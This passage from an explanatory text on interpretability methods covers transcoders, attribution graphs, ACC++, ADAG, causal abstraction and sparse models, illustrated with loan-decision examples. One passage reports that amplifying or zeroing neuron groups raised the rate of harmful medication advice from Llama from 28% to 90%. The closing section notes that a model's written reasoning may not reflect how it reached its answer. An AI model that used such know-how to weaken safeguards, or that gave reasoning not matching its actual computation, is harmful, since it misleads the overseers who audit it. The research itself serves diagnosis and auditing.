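Here x_ℓ is the residual stream, E_ℓ is the matrix that maps it to features, and each D is a matrix that maps features in one layer to outputs in another. JumpReLU keeps a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training minimizes the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real MLP output, plus a penalty on active features.

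The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token and an error of 21.7%. Training a transcoder is expensive. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, takes about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

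Letting features write across layers makes the graphs shorter. Models often repeat a piece of information from layer to layer to keep it from fading. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained layer by layer gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features at layer 1. In a comparison on an analogy about capitals, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The shorter graph may leave out something real. In the longer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show.

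Replacing every MLP with the transcoder gives a replacement model that can run on its own. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, since the researchers kept only those where the original model's prediction was correct but its confidence was below 80%. Even so, a replacement that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular decision.

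### An exact copy for one prompt

The researchers correct for this by making a separate copy of the replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they measure the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction and add it back as a constant, called an error node. They also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

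That match is no evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes guarantee it however bad the transcoder is. (Whether the copy reaches its output in the same way as the original is a separate question, which the next section takes up.) The purpose of the copy is to make the arithmetic simple. With attention and rescaling frozen, and with features in place of the MLPs' nonlinearities, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The effect of one feature on the input of another is then a plain product:

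edge from s to t = a_s × w_s→t

Here a_s is how active feature s is, and w_s→t is the weight between the two features for this prompt. The weight comes from

w_s→t = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ→t · e_t

where d_s,ℓ is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the vector with which t reads the residual stream, and the sum covers the layers from s up to the one before t. J_ℓ→t is a Jacobian with everything frozen. It adds up all the routes between the two points, through attention heads and skip connections. One backward pass for each target gives all of its incoming edges.

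Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a Texas feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5, from a "say a capital" feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.3, and from an error node that adds 0.1. Its total input is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 3.0. If its threshold is 1, it activates at 3.0, and the Texas feature supplied two thirds of that. As in the loan formula, the input to each node in the graph is a sum of separate contributions.

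### How much of the answer has been traced

An edge covers only the direct effect of one node on another. To find out how much a node matters to the output along all routes, Ameisen and colleagues first drop the minus signs and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. Edges of +3 and −1 become 0.75 and 0.25. If A is the table of these shares, the total influence of every node on every other is

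B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct routes, A² the routes with two steps, and so on, with the shares along each route multiplied together. The series ends by itself because the graph has no loops. Influence measures how much a node matters but not in which direction, since a strong push against the answer counts the same as a strong push for it.

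Take a small graph in which the output gets 0.4 of its input straight from the prompt and 0.6 from a single feature. Half of that feature's own input comes from the prompt, and the other half is unexplained error. The traced share is then

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

and the remaining 0.3 leads back to an error node, where the trail stops. An error node has no incoming edges, so there is nothing further to follow.

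The untraced share of an answer grows with the number of steps. If 80% of the input to each step can be traced and an answer takes five steps in a row, 0.8⁵, or about 33%, can be traced all the way back to the prompt. About two-thirds of the answer would be untraced, even though each step looked well explained.

This is why Ameisen and colleagues report two scores. The replacement score is the share traced from end to end, 0.7 in the small graph. Completeness gives partial credit by averaging the explained share of inputs over all nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. In the five-step chain it would be 80%, which on its own would make the tracing look much better than it is. On one of their test prompts, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had a similar completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37.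 Path length probably explains much of the gap, since at 80% per step a path of 2.3 steps keeps about 60% and one of 3.7 steps keeps about 44%.

### Pruning and labelling

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The pruning procedure ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, normally 80%. It then keeps the edges that account for 98% of what remains. For a prompt in which the model had to finish an acronym, different settings gave these results:

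| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers completeness by 17 points, because everything removed counts as unexplained. The default is a compromise between keeping the graph readable and capturing what the model did, and Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of thresholds arbitrary.

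The remaining features have no names yet, so a researcher labels each one by reading the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes more likely. The researcher then combines features that play the same role into groups called supernodes. In another acronym prompt, three different features responded to the word "Digital", and the team grouped them because only the word's first letter mattered there. Grouping features depends on judgement, and no automatic method the team tried could produce all the groupings it needed.

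Labelling is also easy to get wrong. In the addition example, the researchers at first mistook the feature for "6 plus 9" for one representing "sums ending in 5". They could correct this because they could check the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no complete list of cases to check for refusals or creditworthiness. Features can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve, so the label "say during" would have been too broad for any one feature.

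### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in a series of case studies, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The best-known case study uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have identified Texas first, or it might have learned to associate Dallas and "capital" with Austin directly.

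The attribution graph in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* contains both a route from Dallas to Austin through Texas and a shortcut. In the first route, features for Dallas, with some help from features for "state", activate a group of Texas features. Features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the model name some capital. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through a "say Austin" group. The shortcut is a direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" that bypasses Texas.

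These findings describe the copy, so the researchers tested them on Haiku itself. They set one group of features at a time to minus twice its normal activity and measured how the others changed. Suppressing the Dallas features also shut off the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model favoured other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that weren't capitals. Lindsey and colleagues had fixed their labels and groups before running these tests, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

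They then replaced the Texas features with features they had found using similar prompts about other places. With California in place of Texas, the model answered Sacramento, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Georgia gave Atlanta, British Columbia gave Victoria, China gave Beijing, and the Byzantine Empire gave Constantinople. Some of the features for places other than American states had to be made stronger before the answer changed.

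This is good evidence that Haiku has a Texas step and that the step can control the answer. It doesn't show how much the Texas step and the shortcut each contributed to the original "Austin". Suppressing Dallas cuts off both routes, and a strong enough California signal could override the shortcut however large its contribution. An audit trail that reported only "Dallas, Texas, Austin" would omit the shortcut, which is also a cause of the answer.

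The steps can also occur several words before the answer. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". In the graph, "rabbit" traced back to features active at the line break, before Haiku had begun the second line. When the researchers added features for a chosen word at the line break in 25 other poems, Haiku ended the second line with that word in 70% of cases.

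These are the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### How well the graphs predict experiments

To check the method more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. So the graph shows fairly reliably which connections are strong, though it often ranks two of them in the wrong order.

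The way the graph is built nearly guarantees some of that agreement. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites B and B excites C. With attention frozen, suppressing A should lower B, because the edge from A to B is a direct product of known weights. Only the effects on C and on the output test whether the model works as the graph implies.

A stricter test was to disturb the same point in the original model and its copy and compare the downstream effects. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, a difference in direction of about 37 degrees. The differences then grew from layer to layer. The copy reproduced the size of the effects much less accurately than their direction, and the errors in size were worse for transcoders with more features, even though adding features improved most other scores.

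The tests on Dallas still came out well because they were coarse. The researchers changed the activity of whole groups of features, often by far more than its normal level, and checked whether the answer changed in the expected direction. In the *Circuit Tracing* experiments, they also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. A graph can pass such tests and still be wrong about the strength of most of its edges. Its broad outline is more reliable than its numbers, and its connections between nearby layers are more reliable than its long chains.

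### What attention moved, and why

With attention frozen, a graph has the same gap as Golden's formula because it shows what attention moved but not why. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer and little else. That source is easy to guess from the text, and the graph doesn't show how the model picked the name out from all the other words.

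The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to features on the label of option B but omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct. For a refused loan, the equivalent would be a graph that traced the word "refuse" to the list of permitted answers in the lender's instructions.

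Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. Queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream. If the residual stream at two positions is a sum of features, a head's score for them therefore splits into a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ over all pairs (i, j) of strength of i × strength of j × match(i, j)

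Feature i is at the position that is looking, feature j is at the position it looks at, and match(i, j) is fixed by the head's weights. (There are also terms for a constant bias and for whatever the features leave unexplained.)

In the Aunt Sally case, the important heads looked both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by linking it to the word before it. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what the important heads could match, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and produced common aunt names instead. They had to do this in roughly 3–10% of all heads. When they froze the remaining heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that some of the remaining heads normally compensate when others are disrupted, as in the Hydra effect.

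For the multiple-choice question, the heads matched a "correct answer" feature on 1945 with features showing that the model had to choose an option. The original graph had not shown this step. Experiments that suppressed the "correct answer" feature on option B and added it to A or C supported this account.

The extension has its own drawbacks. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features, so Kamath and colleagues switched to sparse autoencoders at every layer, which break each route into single steps. But edges that pass through an MLP are then no longer linear. The method also explains attention scores, while what a head moves depends on attention weights, which are calculated from the scores of all positions. A score of 5 gets about 98% of the attention if the only other position scores 1, but 50% if the other position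 also scores 5. Explaining why a head attended to "Sally" may therefore also require knowing why nothing else scored as high, which researchers still have to work out by hand.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a method that works directly with the model's weights, without a replacement model. It starts from one head that attends from one token to another. It splits the head's comparison of queries and keys into separate channels and treats what each earlier component writes into each channel as a candidate signal. It ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients, and removes them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals count as the causes, and the procedure repeats for the heads that sent them. ACC++ needs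 one forward pass of the model and no corrupted prompts.

Compared with the method's predecessor, ACC, the graphs are much smaller. The task in the first three rows is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to":

| Task and model | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Nodes, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 | 85 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 76 |
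| Names, Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 | 87 |
| Choosing "he" or "she", GPT-2 small | 263 | 28 | 27 |
| Choosing "he" or "she", Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 | 8 |

Franco and colleagues had one language model write a short description of each signal and another check whether the description fitted texts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random texts. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. This is a weak test, since a description only has to do better than chance. Gemma-2 2B, by far the largest of the three models, also had the lowest figure. The method may therefore work less well on models many times larger, though three models from different families can't establish a trend.

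They also traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. An MLP at layer 17 adds a signal to the last word, "is", that makes a head in the next layer look for geographic associations. This head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. Texas does not appear in their account. Gemma may reach the answer differently from Haiku, but ACC++ could also have missed the step, because it does not trace what led an MLP to write a signal. If an MLP at the word "Dallas" turned Dallas into Texas, and a later one turned Texas into Austin, the ACC++ graph would not show it. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs do trace steps through MLPs, but they don't explain why a head attends to a particular word, as ACC++ does.

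Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) take a related approach to attention in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They split the space in which queries and keys interact into a few components that people can interpret.

Because ACC++ takes little compute, Franco and colleagues could compare graphs across many prompts. In GPT-2 small, the graphs for the name task fell into two distinct clusters, depending on which of the two people came first in the sentence. When the recipient came second, as in "Jack and Kelly", several heads marked Kelly as the second item in a pair, and a later head used that mark to locate her name. With the order reversed, the same later head relied on other cues. Pythia-160M's graphs depended more on the exact wording. A person would see these sentences as the same problem, but the models handled them differently, so a lender who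 had traced one refusal couldn't assume that a similar refusal came about in the same way.

### Two hours for one prompt

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* quotes an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt. At that rate, a bank that refuses a thousand applications a month would need about twelve full-time analysts to study just one output token per application.

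*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the reading of attribution graphs. It first traces the MLP neurons that contributed most to an output. For each neuron, it calculates a profile of how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron and how much the neuron contributed to each likely answer. An algorithm groups neurons with similar profiles into supernodes. A language model then describes each supernode, and a second model tries to reconstruct the profile from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction is to the real profile, the higher the description scores.

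Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with a human expert's, using eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. For what activates a group, the expert's descriptions scored 0.78 on average and the language model's scored 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For what a group does to the output, the expert's scored 0.65 and the language model's scored 0.81. The result is striking because this work otherwise takes hours, though the comparison somewhat favours the language model, whose score is for the best of 20 attempts on each group, picked by the same scoring method.

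They then ran the whole pipeline on questions about state capitals, with no human grouping, and set the neurons in one group at a time to zero:

| Group set to zero | Llama's answer to the Dallas question |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4% |

Removing the "Dallas Texas" group weakened "Austin" but left it as the top answer, whereas suppressing Dallas in Haiku removed "Austin" from the top. This could be because the models differ and Lindsey and colleagues pushed their features well below zero. The result would also fit if part of the answer came through neurons outside the group, by a shortcut or a backup. Most of the other groups had little effect when removed on their own.

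ADAG's most practical test used a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous advice. A user in a hurry complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice and asks what to do with five leftover pills. Llama's answer was harmful in 28% of runs. When Arora and colleagues set a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero, harmful answers rose to 88%, but incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%. Doubling another group, which responded to the word "ridiculous", raised harmful answers from 28% to 90%, and setting it to zero cut them to 12%. Developers could use these results as leads when investigating why a safeguard failed.

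However, a large effect doesn't confirm that a group's label is right. Setting a third group, "urgent medication reminders", to zero eliminated harmful answers. Arora and colleagues think that this group handles following instructions in general, so its label describes the prompts they studied better than it describes what the group does. A person still has to choose the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals and 20 for the pills.

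### Where the trail goes blank

An unusual prompt can fill a graph with error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for a program that searches for passwords, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active at the end of the prompt, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. The transcoder's training data contained few texts like this. The method is weakest on strange inputs, which are often the ones investigators care about most.

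ADAG avoids the problem by tracing the model's own neurons and leaving its forward pass untouched, so it has no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues say their earlier work showed that graphs made of neurons can be about as compact as graphs made of sparse-autoencoder features. But the neurons still have mixed meanings, which is why the grouping matters so much. ADAG also treats nonlinear steps as constant multipliers, as Golden did, and stops at the queries and keys, so it couldn't explain Aunt Sally either.

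Features that stayed inactive are the hardest causes to find. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names, so a question about Michael Jordan switches them off. They should stay on for a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person. If the model makes something up about someone it doesn't know, part of the reason is that the "can't answer" features failed to become active, and a graph that contains only active features has no node for them.

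Researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters, and Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. Without a suspicion, researchers have tens of millions of inactive features to choose from. By contrast, a graph can show ADAG's "not[southern capitals]" group because its neurons were active and suppressed "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active, but they leave this idea for future work. In a loan decision, the inactive feature might be one that would have sent the application to a human reviewer, and the applicant's graph would not show what had switched it off.

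## Whether a reconstructed trail is the true one

Suppose a lender's model approves applicants who have both a steady job (x) and a guarantor (y), and two investigators open it up to see how. One reports that the model computes "x AND y". The other reports "NOT (NOT x OR NOT y)", meaning that the model checks whether anything is missing and approves if nothing is. Both accounts are right about every applicant:

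| x | y | x AND y | NOT x OR NOT y | NOT (NOT x OR NOT y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Looking inside the model may not show which of two accounts is true. Suppose it has a neuron that is 1 for applicants with both a job and a guarantor, and 0 for everyone else. One investigator reads a 1 as "both present", and another reads it as "nothing missing". If we force the neuron to 0, both expect a refusal, so the test doesn't distinguish their readings. This ambiguity is harmless, because the readings differ only in wording and a refused applicant would get the same advice under either.

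Other rival accounts differ in substance as well as wording. Suppose the lender also requires a clean payment record (z). The model might combine job and guarantor first, as (x AND y) AND z, or guarantor and record first, as x AND (y AND z). These accounts also give the same decision for every applicant, but patching can distinguish them. The model refuses both Ann, who lacks only a job, and Bea, who lacks only a clean record. Suppose we copy the intermediate result from Bea's run into Ann's. If that result is "x AND y", it is 1 for Bea, and the patched run approves Ann because her record is clean. If it is "y AND z", it is 0 for Bea, and the patched run still refuses Ann.

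A network can also contain several complete mechanisms. Suppose three neurons each compute x AND y, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is on. Each neuron alone reproduces all the model's decisions, and so does any pair or the full set, which makes seven circuits. With twenty such neurons there would be over a million. A method that searches for a small circuit returns one of them without any sign that others exist. The self-repair experiments suggest that real models have considerable redundancy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier work that matched many different algorithms to the same network.

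People don't need a unique explanation if they only want to predict a model's decisions. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) take the pragmatic view that a circuit should describe a behavior briefly and help people predict or control it. Any of the seven circuits predicts the decision for every applicant. But suppose the model can refuse an applicant because of her income or her postcode, and in her case either was enough. A circuit with only the income route would correctly predict the refusal but leave out the postcode route, which might be illegal. A court deciding whether the lender discriminated would need to know about that route too.

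### A formal standard for a match

Causal abstraction turns the test with Ann and Bea into a general standard. Researchers write their account as an algorithm with named intermediate values and specify which part of the network's hidden states holds each value. The account matches the network if every change to a value in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as the corresponding change in the network.

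Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrate this with the carry in addition. For 17 + 25, the proposed algorithm stores a carry of 1 and arrives at 42. With the carry of 0 from 30 + 47, it answers 32 instead. The researchers then patch the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the carry from the network's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If the network also answers 32, the two agree on this pair of sums. The overall score is called interchange intervention accuracy:

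accuracy = pairs on which the altered network and the altered algorithm agree ÷ all pairs tested

A value such as the carry rarely has neurons of its own. A method called distributed alignment search therefore transforms the hidden state, swaps some of the transformed numbers between two runs, and transforms the result back. It learns the transformation by training it to make the network follow the algorithm. Researchers usually allow only linear transformations such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

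Sutter and colleagues proved that the restriction is essential. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, if the transformation can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. The most important assumptions are that each layer's hidden state retains enough information to identify the whole input, and that every layer has, for each possible answer, a hidden state that leads to it. A complicated enough transformation can then create a perfect match on its own, by identifying the input, working out what the altered algorithm would answer, and inserting a hidden state that makes the network give that answer.

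This also happened in experiments. Like Franco and colleagues, Sutter and colleagues used the task of naming the recipient in sentences about two people. Their proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear transformation, the algorithm matched untrained language models with random weights with 100% accuracy. It also matched fully trained models that were too small to do the task, though less well. Even a perfect score with such a transformation is therefore not evidence of how a model works.

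The transformation failed when the test sentences contained names it had not been trained on. Sutter and colleagues therefore think that success on new inputs should be a crucial part of such tests. Allowing only linear transformations also avoids the problem, but this assumes that models store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. In one 410-million-parameter model, the linear match rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, which is reassuring. But the match was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear transformation may learn part of the task itself.

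Dalton's linear search for a carry failed, but a flexible enough search would find one whether or not the model uses it.

### Influence without the function

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that even an attribution graph with every number right is incomplete, because it records how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that relates them. If a job and a guarantor get equal shares of the credit for a decision, for example, the decision may have required both (an AND gate) or only one of them (an OR gate), and Shapley values have the same ambiguity. A full explanation would be a computational graph, which also includes the operation at each node, so that someone could calculate the output from it without the original model.

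The numbers can also be wrong when they come from gradients. One example is an attention head with a saturated softmax, where one position already gets almost all the attention. Suppose a head compares two positions with scores of 10 and 0, and a single feature supplies the whole score of 10. The first position then gets 99.995% of the attention. The slope at this point is only 0.000045 in attention weight per unit of score, so the first-order estimate for removing the feature is 10 × 0.000045 = 0.00045. Removing it actually makes the scores equal and lowers the weight to 0.5, a change more than a thousand times as large as the estimate. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their own graphs have this problem.

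### Taking the weights apart

Their main proposal is to decompose a model's weights instead of its hidden states. The method, called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), approximates each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far the incoming vector points along one direction, V, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, U, to the result. For every token, a separate network estimates how necessary each piece is, from g = 0 to g = 1. VPD then weakens the unnecessary pieces to check that the model's output stays the same:

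strength of a piece = g + (1 − g) × r, with r anywhere from 0 to 1

A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can have any strength. Training draws some values of r at random and chooses others to change the output as much as possible. It rewards decompositions that keep the output nearly unchanged in both cases and need few pieces per token.

Testing many combinations matters because pieces can cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all supposedly unnecessary pieces together would miss both. VPD has to keep both, because removing only one changes the score. The same requirement rules out an extreme decomposition described by Bushnaq and colleagues, which has a separate set of weights for every training example, each producing the right output for that example. It would reproduce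 all the model's answers on its training data but reveal nothing about how the model computes them.

Any combination of VPD's pieces is a valid set of weights for the original model, so researchers don't have to guess the right form for a replacement, as they do with a transcoder. A transcoder may learn a different internal structure from the model it imitates. VPD also covers attention layers, where many of its pieces span several heads. As a demonstration, the team edited one piece by hand to change which emoticons the model predicts.

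So far, the researchers have applied the decomposition method only to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition has about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average token needs 205. When the researchers ran the model with only the necessary pieces, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 8–12% of its training. So these pieces leave out much of what the model had learned.

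A determined search could also find combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces that severely distorted the output. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change from the original output, with 0 meaning identical predictions, as 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. They think complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, because a long search can exploit random interference between pieces that play almost no part in normal operation, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They also still used attribution graphs to connect the pieces, and mostly left the functions that relate them for future work.

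### The smallest circuit is hard to find

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always settle which of several rivals is the true one, since the network with three identical neurons has three smallest circuits. Finding a smallest circuit is also extremely hard. Adolfi and colleagues showed that in networks made up only of MLP layers, deciding whether some circuit below a given size reproduces the output is NP-complete, even for a single input. No known method solves such problems in a manageable time in the worst case as the network grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Requiring the circuit to work for all possible inputs makes the problem even harder.

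The difficulty remains even in networks with few layers, and Adolfi and colleagues also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation. These are worst-case results, so trained networks might have some regular structure that makes the search easier. The researchers accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it.

A quasi-minimal circuit is easier to find. It reproduces the output and includes at least one neuron known to be essential for doing so, though it may also contain many useless ones. Suppose we delete a network's neurons one at a time in a fixed order. The full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't, so at some point a single deletion must turn a right output into a wrong one. We can find such a point by testing the network with half its neurons deleted, then repeatedly halving whichever range starts with a right output and ends with a wrong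 one. This takes about 20 runs for a million neurons.

According to Adolfi and colleagues, ACDC sometimes gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but it is unlikely to find minimal ones reliably. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that deleting parts one at a time can stop at a circuit that is not minimal. For example, deleting either of the two pieces that add and subtract 5 changes the score, so the search keeps both, although it could have deleted them together.

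Researchers can also check a small group of neurons thoroughly. If they suspect that 20 neurons back each other up, they can test every combination of deletions in a small model, since there are only about a million. For problems that concern a single input, they can also translate the search into a standard logic problem, which existing software can often solve quickly. A circuit found this way is not guaranteed to work for other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between one input and all inputs partly explains why some circuits pass tests on one dataset and then fail on another.

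### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can directly measure whether a method finds the true circuit only if they already know that circuit. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a model to name the recipient using a circuit they had chosen. Each method ranked the model's connections by importance. Its score is the probability that a connection from the true circuit ranks above one from outside it, so 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

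For ordinary models, whose true circuits nobody knows, they measured how closely circuits of different sizes reproduced the full model's behavior. Lower scores are better here, and 0 is perfect.

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Names, Llama 3.1 8B (lower is better) | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
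| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | not tested | not tested |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Patching every connection reproduced GPT-2's behavior best, but in a different model with a known circuit, it ranked the circuit's connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each connection separately and so can miss joint effects. The two scores don't contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to treat a close match in behavior as proof that a method has found the right connections.

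The benchmark also uses interchange intervention accuracy to test whether methods can locate a particular intermediate value. On easy multiple-choice science questions, distributed alignment search scored 84% at the best layer when locating where Llama stores the position of the right answer. For the carry in two-digit addition, it scored only 65%, and no method did better than chance on Gemma 2 2B. As in Dalton's experiments, the models may store the carry nonlinearly or not use one at all. The parallel routes that Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku work without one.

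Features from sparse autoencoders did no better overall than the model's own neurons. The best layer scored 67% with these features and 82% with neurons for the position of the right answer in Llama. The benchmark didn't test transcoders, the related method behind many attribution graphs, but the result shows that a feature with a readable label isn't necessarily a better unit for tracing a model's computation.

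### Models that need no reconstruction

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to read, instead of an opaque model with a separate explanation. A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the opaque model, so people could use the explanation alone. If the explanation is not completely faithful, it is wrong about some decisions, and a refused applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

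Rudin argues, against the usual objection, that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones, or nearly so, when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income and number of missed payments. If so, a lender who chooses an opaque model gives up the explanation for little or no gain in accuracy. This is a strong argument in credit scoring, where FICO already trains its models with logistic regression. A lender who claims to need a more complex model should at least have to show how much accuracy it adds.

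A bigger problem for her argument is its limited scope. A simple model can replace a neural network that scores a table of twenty columns, but not a chatbot that summarises an applicant's letters for a loan officer. The words of a letter or a conversation don't come in columns with a fixed meaning, and nobody has found a short formula that can answer questions about them.

OpenAI has tried to make language models themselves easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The paper reports that, on a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted text about equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired performance,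 so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights each had an interpretable role, far more than in dense models. The zero weights need no explanation, and together with the interpretable ones they make up a large share of the model.

Sparsity makes models less capable. The follow-up describes sparse models as retaining only "some language modeling capability", and its test models, one trained on code and one on simple stories, are far less capable than current chatbots. The 16-fold comparison doesn't reflect this loss because it matches models by how well they predict text, not by how much computing power they need to reach that level.

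OpenAI's researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, to make use of sparse models without giving up capable ones. They connected the two with "bridges", linear maps that translate the hidden states of one model into those of the other. The training keeps text prediction accurate when some layers come from one model and some from the other. An investigator could then look for a mechanism in the sparse model and test it in the dense one. The bridges don't guarantee that the dense model uses the same mechanism, because two models can exchange hidden states and still compute their answers differently.

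## Written reasoning as a record of how an answer was reached

A chain of thought is the only part of a language model's working that people can read without special tools. Suppose a model that assesses loans writes, "Repayments would take 45% of her income. The limit is 40%. Refuse." If the model reached its answer this way, those sentences make a better audit trail than an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes. But the model may do much of its computation in its layers between written words, and its written reasoning may not match how it reached the answer.

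### The only way back to the first layer

In a standard transformer, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and attention also carries it from earlier tokens to later ones. Layer 30 at the tenth token can therefore pass a result to layer 31 at the eleventh, but the result can reach layer 3 only through the text, in a token that the next forward pass reads.

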